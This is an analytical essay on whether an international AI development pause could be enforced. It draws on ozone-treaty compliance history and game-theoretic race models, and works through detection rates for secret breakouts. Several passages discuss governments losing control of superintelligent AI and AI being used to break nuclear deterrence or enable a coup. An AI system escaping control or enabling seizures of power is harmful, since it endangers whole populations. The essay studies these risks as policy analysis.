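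Damage to the ozone layer grows in proportion to emissions and stops growing when emissions stop. Responding to cheating after seven years is therefore nearly as useful as responding after one, and there were decades in which to respond.

Governments also had little to gain from cheating. Chinese foam makers saved money on a blowing agent, but China as a country got only slightly cheaper insulation and was considerably embarrassed. Once outsiders had shown where the gas came from, its government had little reason to protect the firms. The smugglers were private traders too. The Russian government did have a stake in its factories, but the sums were small enough for donors to pay. No government in these cases secretly broke the treaty to gain power over its rivals.

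The known cases may not be representative, since a careful cheat might never have been caught. But anyone who makes enough CFC-11 to matter will eventually change its concentration in the air around the world, and scientists can measure this without entering the country that made it. Hidden computing leaves no such global trace, though inspectors would have other methods.

The record shows that a mild procedure can manage violations that are commercial, slow to do harm and hard to hide forever. How widely that lesson applies depends on why everyone else complied.

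### Two explanations for good compliance

One school of thought holds that states generally mean to keep their treaties and mostly break them by accident. Its best-known statement is by two lawyers, Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*. They name three common reasons for an apparent breach:

- the wording of the treaty is ambiguous;
- the state lacks the money, skills or administration to do what it promised;
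- the changes that the treaty requires take time.

Four years after the ozone treaty was signed, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report their CFC consumption. A group of experts concluded that most of the countries that had failed to report were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. Punishing these countries would not have made them able to report.

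Chayes and Chayes also explain why states would comply when nobody forces them to. A government doesn't have to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and negotiations give it a chance to shape the terms. After that, its officials follow the rule by default, and reopening the question takes time and political effort. Governments also feel some obligation to keep their word. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective. On this view, members should respond to a breach with clearer rules, technical help and more openness, which is close to what the ozone procedure provides.

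They treat the general tendency to comply as a working assumption that nobody can prove with statistics. They also argue that a treaty doesn't need perfect compliance, any more than a motorway needs every driver to stay below the speed limit. Violations only have to stay at an acceptable level, which depends on how much the other members are relying on the promise. They expect national security treaties to require strict compliance because the stakes are so high, although they note that states have tolerated some violations even there.

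That last point matters for anyone who cites this school in favour of a gentle AI treaty, because if one undetected project could decide the balance of power, the acceptable number of violations is close to zero.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but argue that this is weak evidence about enforcement. States choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect members to break. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut and still makes few mistakes. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

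They measure difficulty by the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because members gain almost nothing by breaking it, but members gain more by breaking a deep one, so it needs a stronger deterrent.

They illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. If one breaks the agreement, the other goes back to high tariffs for a while. Each country values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. Under the model's assumed payoffs, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5% survives if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment can support a cut of at most about 37%.

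The principle behind these numbers is simple. Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain of G, and that each year of punishment costs the cheat L, the yearly benefit it used to get from the agreement. If the punishment starts a year later and lasts n years, it deters cheating when

G ≤ L(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

Two years of punishment can deter a gain of up to 1.85 times L, and permanent punishment can deter a gain of up to 19 times L. This method cannot deter a larger gain, however patient the other country is.

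The calculation also assumes that the other country will still be able to punish cheating next year. That is safe to assume for tariffs or refrigerants, but a successful breakout in AI would make it false, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent the punishment.

Downs and colleagues cite trade as real-world evidence. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade rules after the Second World War, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose members can block a ruling or retaliation only if they all agree. The history of European integration is similar. In both cases, enforcement grew stronger as the agreements grew deeper. This doesn't quite prove that the deeper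 agreements would have failed without stronger enforcement, although governments presumably had a reason to accept stronger courts.

Downs and colleagues consider the ozone treaty shallow. They say that it gave states few benefits from cooperation and little incentive to defect, and that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. If they are right, its good compliance record is weak evidence that states would comply with a treaty they had more incentive to break.

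### Did the treaty change what states did?

The claim that the ozone treaty was shallow rests largely on statistical work by two economists. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch (1994) studied how much countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s. They reasoned that if each country was acting on its own, richer countries would cut more, because they can afford more of everything, including a healthier atmosphere. National income and two measures of a country's preferences explained most of the variation in the cuts. They concluded that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". A later version, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997), again reported that the cuts were consistent with countries acting separately in their own interest.

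The same method gave a different result for a treaty on sulphur emissions in Europe, so it doesn't find selfish behaviour everywhere. But a result that is only consistent with selfish behaviour is weak evidence for it. Rich countries might also cut more because they had agreed to, or because they had more CFCs to cut. The data compare 1986 with 1989, and the treaty came into force only at the start of 1989, so the test covers the first cuts at best, and not the full phase-out that members agreed on in 1990.

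Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of the emission figures were imputed, or estimated from other information. The imputed figures overstated the cuts, and the method of estimation seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that governments had reported to the United Nations, the results contradicted the predicted relationship.

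Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments would have based their decisions on the figures they used, because those were the ones available at the time. They added that the reported figures may mislead because some large producers were probably stockpiling CFCs. The stockpiling point is reasonable. The argument about available figures applies better to what a government believed about other countries than to what it did itself, because those figures could still be wrong about its own cuts. After this exchange, the original result looks too fragile to support the claim that the treaty was only symbolic.

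Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to answer the larger question of what would have happened over the long run without a treaty. They took the years 1976 to 1988, when people knew that CFCs might harm the ozone layer but no treaty limited them, and estimated how production per person changed with income in 29 countries. In their equation, production first rises with income and then falls. With income per person, y, in thousands of 1986 dollars, the part of the equation that depends on current income is

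3.564y − 0.111y²

This reaches its maximum when y is 3.564 ÷ (2 × 0.111), or about 16. So a country acting alone would keep increasing its production until its income reached about $16,000 per person. In 1988, the United States and Canada were the only countries in the data above that level.

Swanson and Mason then projected production to 2050. Rich countries would have stopped making CFCs even without the treaty, but growth in poor countries would have more than offset the drop. World production in 2050 would have been 2.3 to 2.8 times its 1988 level. The treaty required it to be zero from 2010, apart from small exemptions.

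They also have an explanation for the large cuts that developing countries made before joining. A developing country could get the treaty's special terms, and later its funding, only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person. Some countries may therefore have cut early in order to qualify, which would make those cuts an effect of the treaty. This is plausible for countries that were close to the threshold, but countries far below it did not need to cut to qualify.

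The projection has serious weaknesses. Companies kept national production figures secret, so Swanson and Mason divided the world total among countries according to their output of two related chemicals. China is missing from the data. The estimate of the squared term, which determines where production starts to fall, is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The projection is also compared with what the treaty required rather than with what countries actually did.

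The projection also assumes that people would have gone on treating CFCs after 1988 as they had before. Scientists announced the ozone hole only in 1985, near the end of the period. Some governments would surely have done more about CFCs as evidence of harm grew, and substitutes might have appeared without a treaty, although probably later. The treaty's effect could therefore be much smaller than the projection suggests. An effect of zero would be surprising, because it would mean that even without the treaty, poor countries would have given up a cheap and useful chemical, at their own expense, for a benefit that went mostly to others.

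The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The first cuts came mainly from rich countries, for which the treaty may well have been shallow. The American cost estimates support this, since the United States would have gained by cutting alone. The treaty was deep for poor countries. Swanson and Mason estimate that the poorest group of countries bore about 65% of the lost production value in one of their middle scenarios. Yet the total loss in that scenario was only about $1.6 billion, close to what rich countries were putting into the Fund.

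If this is right, neither school fully explains the compliance record. The treaty required many of its members to make a real change, contrary to what Downs and colleagues suggest. Good faith and technical advice helped keep those members in, but rich countries also paid them to comply and threatened to restrict their trade if they stayed out.

A more recent study of regional trade agreements by Lundberg and colleagues gives the managerial school some support. Signing an agreement tended to raise a country's use of ozone-depleting chemicals relative to its limit, though usually not above it. If the agreement contained a promise to control those chemicals or to obey the ozone treaty, the increase shrank or disappeared. Letting trading partners enforce that promise through the agreement's dispute procedure made no clear difference.

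So a written commitment may change behaviour even without a penalty. But these countries were deciding how far below their limits to stay, and the temptation was small. We can't tell from this finding whether countries would keep an unenforced promise if the temptation were large.

### Barrett's answer

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, says that Chayes and Chayes consider compliance without asking why states join treaties, and that Downs and colleagues fail to distinguish refusing to join from breaking the rules. International law expects states to keep the treaties they have signed, but it doesn't oblige them to sign any.

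To see how much this matters, he assumes that Chayes and Chayes are right and that every member always complies. Deep cooperation can still fail, because states can stay out. The simplest version of his model shows why. Suppose that there are N countries, that cooperating costs a country c, and that each country that cooperates gives a benefit of d to every country, itself included. If all of them cooperate, each gets

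dN − c

Since c is greater than d, each country would rather leave the work to the others. The others can threaten to stop cooperating if one country leaves. But after it has left, each of them still gets d(N − 1) − c by carrying on, and gets nothing if they all stop. They will carry out the threat only if carrying on is worth no more than nothing:

d(N − 1) ≤ c

Rearranging this shows that the threat is believable only if dN − c, each country's gain from full cooperation, is no greater than d, its gain from one country's contribution.

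The threat to abandon a treaty if one country leaves becomes less credible as the treaty becomes more valuable. With 200 countries, d equal to 1 and c equal to 199.5, each country gains only 0.5 from full cooperation. If one leaves, the rest would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and this keeps everyone in. If c is 50, each country gains 150 from full cooperation, and the other 199 would still get 149 each after one has left. They would not give that up to punish a single free rider, and every country knows it.

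Barrett had earlier applied this kind of reasoning to ozone. Both Downs and colleagues and Swanson and Mason quote his 1994 suggestion that the treaty may not have improved much on what countries would have done separately. His later work treats the treaty as close to full cooperation and credits the trade ban more. Unlike the threat in the model, a trade ban is one that members can carry out without destroying the ozone layer they are trying to protect.

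He also argues that a treaty that can stop its members from leaving needs no separate means of enforcing compliance. The worst thing a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the other members have a credible punishment large enough to deter that, they can easily deter smaller violations. Barrett sees the Russian case as an example, because members responded to a state in breach with the same kind of trade restriction they had designed for states outside the treaty.

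This part of the argument works only if the other members can see the violation. With CFCs, secrecy hardly matters, because a secret producer gains about as much as an open one. With AI, a state that openly leaves a treaty alerts its rivals, who can start racing again the same day, whereas a hidden project keeps all of its lead. Secret cheating could then be worth far more than leaving, so a punishment large enough to keep every state in the treaty might still be too small to deter cheating.

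## Strategic models: whether a lead in AI is worth a race

A hidden AI project seriously threatens other states only if a lead in AI lets a state dominate them. Many people in Washington assume that it does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he is right, T, the payoff from undetected cheating, is enormous. If a lead brings only ordinary commercial and military benefits, T may be small enough for other states to offset.

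### How a small lead could become decisive

People who expect a decisive strategic advantage usually start their argument with the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If two countries' AI both improved by 10% a month, a country with a three-month lead would always have AI about 33% better than its rival's. But if the monthly rate keeps rising, the same three-month lead gives a growing advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in a 2024 essay that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects this and similar claims. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering AI agents now do.

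The lead then has to turn into power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the argument for racing, though it rejects that conclusion. On this argument, AGI would automate most labour, and large groups of AI systems working together would speed up science and the economy. The resulting technology and wealth would then bring military superiority. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and finely designed influence campaigns as possible routes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

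Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining a decisive military advantage from AI, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack is very hard to coerce. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, therefore say that AI would have to break nuclear deterrence. It might do so by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, by disabling command systems, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. The defender might have little time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarines. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If an adversary's AI found a way to track these submarines, the United States could not replace them quickly.

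### Reasons to doubt it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. So the leader may need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and a long time to use that lead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity changed warfare, think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has improved more slowly than software.

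Followers can also catch up. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that returns to extra computing power and data are diminishing, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to reach it. A follower can train models on answers from the leader's model, or steal the model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. A company at the top level could withstand a high-priority operation by a capable state.

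These points about followers apply better to an open race than to a secret breach of a treaty. Nobody can copy a model they don't know exists, and states that keep to the treaty are not developing more advanced models. But a hidden project would probably have fewer chips and people than an open one, so it would build its lead more slowly.

Nuclear deterrence may prove hard to break. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Patell and Guest cite other sceptics, including Coates, Mitre and colleagues, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani. An attacker would have to reduce the damage it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. If a few warheads might still reach its cities, it would have good reason to hold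 back. But Rendall and colleagues warn that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

Rivals might also act before the lead matures. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a state that races: rivals that can spy on its project can keep up by stealing the results, and rivals that can't may attack its data centres while their own deterrents still work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, particularly if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving at explosive speed. Rivals can only steal from or attack a project they know about,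 and a state that cheats on a treaty would try to keep its project secret.

Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the rapid progress that could produce a decisive lead also makes a government more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would have no advantage over anyone. Katzke and Futerman add that a successful project could make a coup much easier, because the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

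None of this rules out a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves conclude only that supporters of a race should "modestly" lower the benefit they expect. Even if the sceptics are right about the technology, a treaty might not be much safer, because governments act on what they fear. Patell and Guest think a foreign government might consider preventive war if it merely believed that American AI threatened its country's survival. The same belief would lower C, the government's payoff from keeping to a treaty.

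### The first race model

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study how states would act if a lead in AI were valuable but AI were also dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

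A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the loser as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by m. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

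s = m/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, m = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, the figure is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and there are no disasters.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with full enmity, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risk, and a leader with a close rival has to hurry. This is a problem for arms control because inspections can show rivals how far each has got. But the teams in this model cannot make an agreement, so the model leaves out the main benefit of inspections.

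The model also assumes that every team must race and that a team that hates its rival considers extinction no worse than the rival's victory. Both assumptions limit how well the model applies to a treaty, and later models relax them.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Supporters of an AI race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate that view with these payoffs, with state A's listed first:

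| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does:

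| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A gets 10 if both hold back and only 2 if it races alone. If B races, A still prefers to race, since it gets 1 instead of 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which both hold back or both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

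In the cheating condition, C is what a state gets when both hold back, and T is what it gets by racing while the other holds back and suspects nothing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T exceeds C and a trust dilemma if it doesn't. Whether an AI treaty could work like the ozone treaty depends heavily on which game better describes the choice states face over AI.

Katzke and Futerman argue from the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence can overpower any army, then losing control of it would destroy the state that built it. Rivals would also have reason to attack the project, and whoever ran it could take over the country. A state that races alone gains only if it survives all three dangers, so its payoff, T, is lower than it first looks.

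In a trust dilemma, A needs some confidence that B will hold back, but perhaps not much. If A assigns probability q to B holding back, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it holds back if q is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. That conclusion depends on their payoffs, which they chose to illustrate the structure of the game. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would have to be at least 50% sure that B would hold back.

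They also give an example that points the other way. In it, an American government thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. A government can therefore recognise every danger on Katzke and Futerman's list and still race if it distrusts its rival enough.

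Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get part of the way to a trust dilemma by revising the payoffs in their table. They lower the payoff from a joint race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may never come. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the strict sense. A state now does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice on these numbers. Their case for restraint depends on their further claim that a state can influence whether its rival races.

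### When one game turns into the other

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research institute RAND, derive the point at which one game becomes the other in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two identical countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which reduces safety. The first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of F, and the other gets a smaller payoff, S. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by r, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

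The two payoffs that matter are

C = (F + S)/2

T = (1 − x)F + xS − r

T is greater than C when

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > r

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, before it counts the danger. If F is 100, S is 20 and x is 0.3, that gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when r is below 16, and above that they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, r would exceed 16 only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than 160, twice the difference between coming first and second.

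A joint race remains stable in this model however large r is. Once one country accelerates, both face r whether or not the other follows, so the other may as well accelerate too. More danger makes a treaty easier to keep but does not stop a race that has already begun.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Until then, the countries earn ordinary benefits from AI, which may be higher or lower if they accelerate. Using the numbers above with r at 7, accelerating alone is worth 9 if AGI arrives in that round. Suppose each country chooses a pace and sticks to it. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% per round, restraint is stable as long as a country that accelerates alone loses more than 1 per round in ordinary benefits. If the chance is 50%, the country has to lose more than 9. So an agreement that looks stable while AGI seems far away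 may weaken as AGI gets closer. The countries can also threaten to race forever if one of them defects, but as with tariffs and other repeated games, they have to notice the defection in time to carry out the threat.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that this model has states choosing before a race begins, when the real race is already under way. Tan, a finance researcher, models two rivals who each compare deploying AGI first with letting the other deploy first. The same catastrophe could follow in both cases, so its harm doesn't affect the comparison, and both deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions for this outcome the "suicide region", and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. On this account, even a smaller AI disaster would not scare the rivals into stopping.

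Tan's result depends on assuming that the second mover gets almost nothing and that the rival will deploy anyway. A treaty that holds removes the second assumption, so the result is a weak objection to signing one, though it is a better guide to what happens if a treaty fails. A government that discovers a rival's secret project would probably speed up its own work, however dangerous it thinks the technology is. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize with the loser, which would narrow the gap between F and S.

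### A model of a moratorium

The most useful model for judging a treaty is probably the one in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Five quantities determine the outcome:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in things like computing power and research. At zero the two states are equal.
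- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W = 1 is a winner-take-all payoff.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, written here as D for disaster, falls on both states. It has no upper limit.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance, and not the capability gap, decides who wins.
- The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused.

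The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. They also note that between 38% and 51% of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31%.

In this model, a state that "pauses" takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but it can still reach superintelligence first. A joint pause is therefore closer to a slow, careful race than to a permanent ban.

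Depending on these quantities, the states end up in one of four situations:

| Situation | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing isn't worth the danger |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

It might seem that a winner-take-all payoff must lead to Preemption, but it doesn't. Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in disaster. The payoffs are

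C = 0.5

T = 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15D)

T is below C once D is greater than about 1.6. Losing safely is worth 0 here, so D measures how much worse a disaster is than defeat. At 1.6, the drop from defeat to disaster is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as extinction has a D of 0 and will race. One that thinks extinction is much worse may prefer a joint pause, even though the loser gets nothing.

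A state needs far more fear to pause while its rival is racing. Pausing then cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and D has to exceed about 8.9 before that sacrifice is worthwhile. It can be worthwhile at all only because the danger in this model comes from the winner. A careful state that wins against the odds prevents the disaster, whereas in RAND's model the damage is done as soon as anyone accelerates. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give these thresholds for equal states:

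| Setting | D needed for a stable joint pause | D needed to pause against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If D lies between the two thresholds, the states are in the Trust situation. The trust they need varies a lot within that range. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state for which D is 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will, but if D is 5, 20% is enough. Inspections can therefore be much weaker between frightened governments than between mildly worried ones.

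When the capability gap is large, the laggard may race while the frontrunner pauses. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused, and D is 3. The frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which it judges worth the danger. This is the Subversion situation, and it suggests that treaty members should worry most about the state that is behind. If D is above about 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

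The exact thresholds deserve little confidence. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, equal states would need a D of about 2.9, rather than 1.6, for a stable joint pause. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications, such as only two states, a single decision, and no option between racing and pausing. They also assume that the contest ends when somebody wins. Their general result is more robust than the numbers because it assumes only that a disaster can be much worse than losing.

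### What governments believe

Governments cannot measure either RAND's r or Roussel and colleagues' D. They will act on their own estimates, which could differ widely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since.

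This is good evidence about scientists and voters, but weaker evidence about the leaders who would decide whether to cheat. Most of it dates from before 2026, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration about catastrophic risk, so signing doesn't show that it would give up a lead.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Trump's slogan about winning AI suggests that he sees a large prize, yet he signed the September safety pledge with technology chiefs. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for an agreement. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Governments that dismiss it see little danger in AI, but they also see no decisive advantage to gain by cheating. The risky period may come when governments have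 started to believe in that advantage but still doubt that AI is dangerous.

A single government that doesn't fear the risks is enough to spoil an agreement. In the example with equal states and W = 1, a government for which D is 1 races whatever its rival does. A government for which D is 5 is willing to keep a joint pause, but it races too once it realises that its rival will race. RAND's model leaves out this problem because Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and risks the same way.

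Even two frightened governments that could otherwise keep a deal might break it if they could do so secretly. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement of Plan A imagined that each government had an algorithm for superintelligence that it could run without the other's knowledge. Refusing to run it, while knowing that the rival might, would require a much stronger belief in the danger than signing the deal did. Roussel and colleagues' two thresholds, 1.6 and 8.9, give a rough idea of how much stronger.

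Governments that fear the danger may still be tempted to cheat a little. Suppose that two governments agree about the danger and set the treaty's limit where it is best for both of them together. If one state went slightly past the limit, it would gain 3, its rival would lose 2 in standing, and the added danger would harm each of them by 1. Together they would lose 1, so the treaty forbids this. But the state that did it would come out 2 ahead, because its rival would bear the lost standing and half of the danger. If both governments became more afraid, they would set a lower limit, and each would still want to go slightly above it.

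A temptation this small is manageable if it doesn't grow. As in the first example of the cheating condition, a 17% chance of detection would deter cheating if getting caught left the state 10 worse off than complying. Governments may also keep a promise they could gain by breaking, as Chayes and Chayes argue they usually do. But a small breach is harder to find than a large one, and a breach of an AI treaty might not stay small. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, describes a world that keeps adding chips and publishing research on algorithms but forbids anyone to use those algorithms. A state that secretly combined the chips and algorithms might reach superintelligence within a week.

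## A worked model of secret cheating during an AI pause

If a secret project can succeed quickly, the other members of a treaty have to find it quickly and then respond. Most work on inspections covers only detection. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves open what response would deter a violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models detection and response together to calculate how long two rivals could sustain a pause in frontier AI development. In the main example, they could sustain it for just under 19 months, while Plan A calls for a five-year pause.

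### The game

Two countries agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. One, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. They agree on a level of monitoring, and each pays for it in advance. Each then secretly decides whether to pause or keep developing.

If one country secretly advances, inspectors have the same chance of detecting it each month. If they detect it in time, the other country can restart its own programme, and the two return to an open race. The breakout succeeds if inspectors are too late or the other country prefers to keep waiting.

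Gan builds the payoffs from a few assumptions, which are the same for both countries. Survival is worth 1, and control over the world that AI creates is worth another 4. Each country expects half of that control if both pause or both race, and a country that breaks out gets all of it. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, with a probability of 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, while pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are then:

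- complying: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- breaking out undetected: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- racing after being caught: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the other country advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

In the cheating condition, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and K is 1.0. T exceeds C, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both countries would race and get 1.0 each.

The fourth payoff determines whether anyone would respond to a breakout. A country that learns of its rival's secret project gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts out of self-interest. The only punishment in the model is the race that would have happened without a treaty, so nobody has to agree on sanctions or carry out an attack.

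### How much detection is enough

The cheating condition gives the lowest detection probability that deters a breakout:

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%

This is fairly low because a cheater loses more by getting caught (1.5) than it gains by succeeding (0.7), both compared with complying.

Gan converts this probability into a rate of inspection. If inspectors find secret projects at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding one within w months is

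1 − e^(−mw)

Suppose inspectors have 12 months to find a secret project. A 32% chance of finding it in time then requires m to be about 0.032, which means they would take 31 months on average to find one. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would usually be too late.

But at this threshold, 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed. The inspections deter cheating by making it not worth the risk, and they give little protection against a government that cheats anyway. A government might do that because it values control more than the example assumes, or because it thinks it is unusually good at hiding things.

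Reducing the success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that. In the example, monitoring at a rate of m costs each country 27 times m. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating (2.5 instead of 1.0), so the highest rate it will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. Even at that rate, inspectors would find slightly less than half of all breakouts within 12 months.

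Adequate monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

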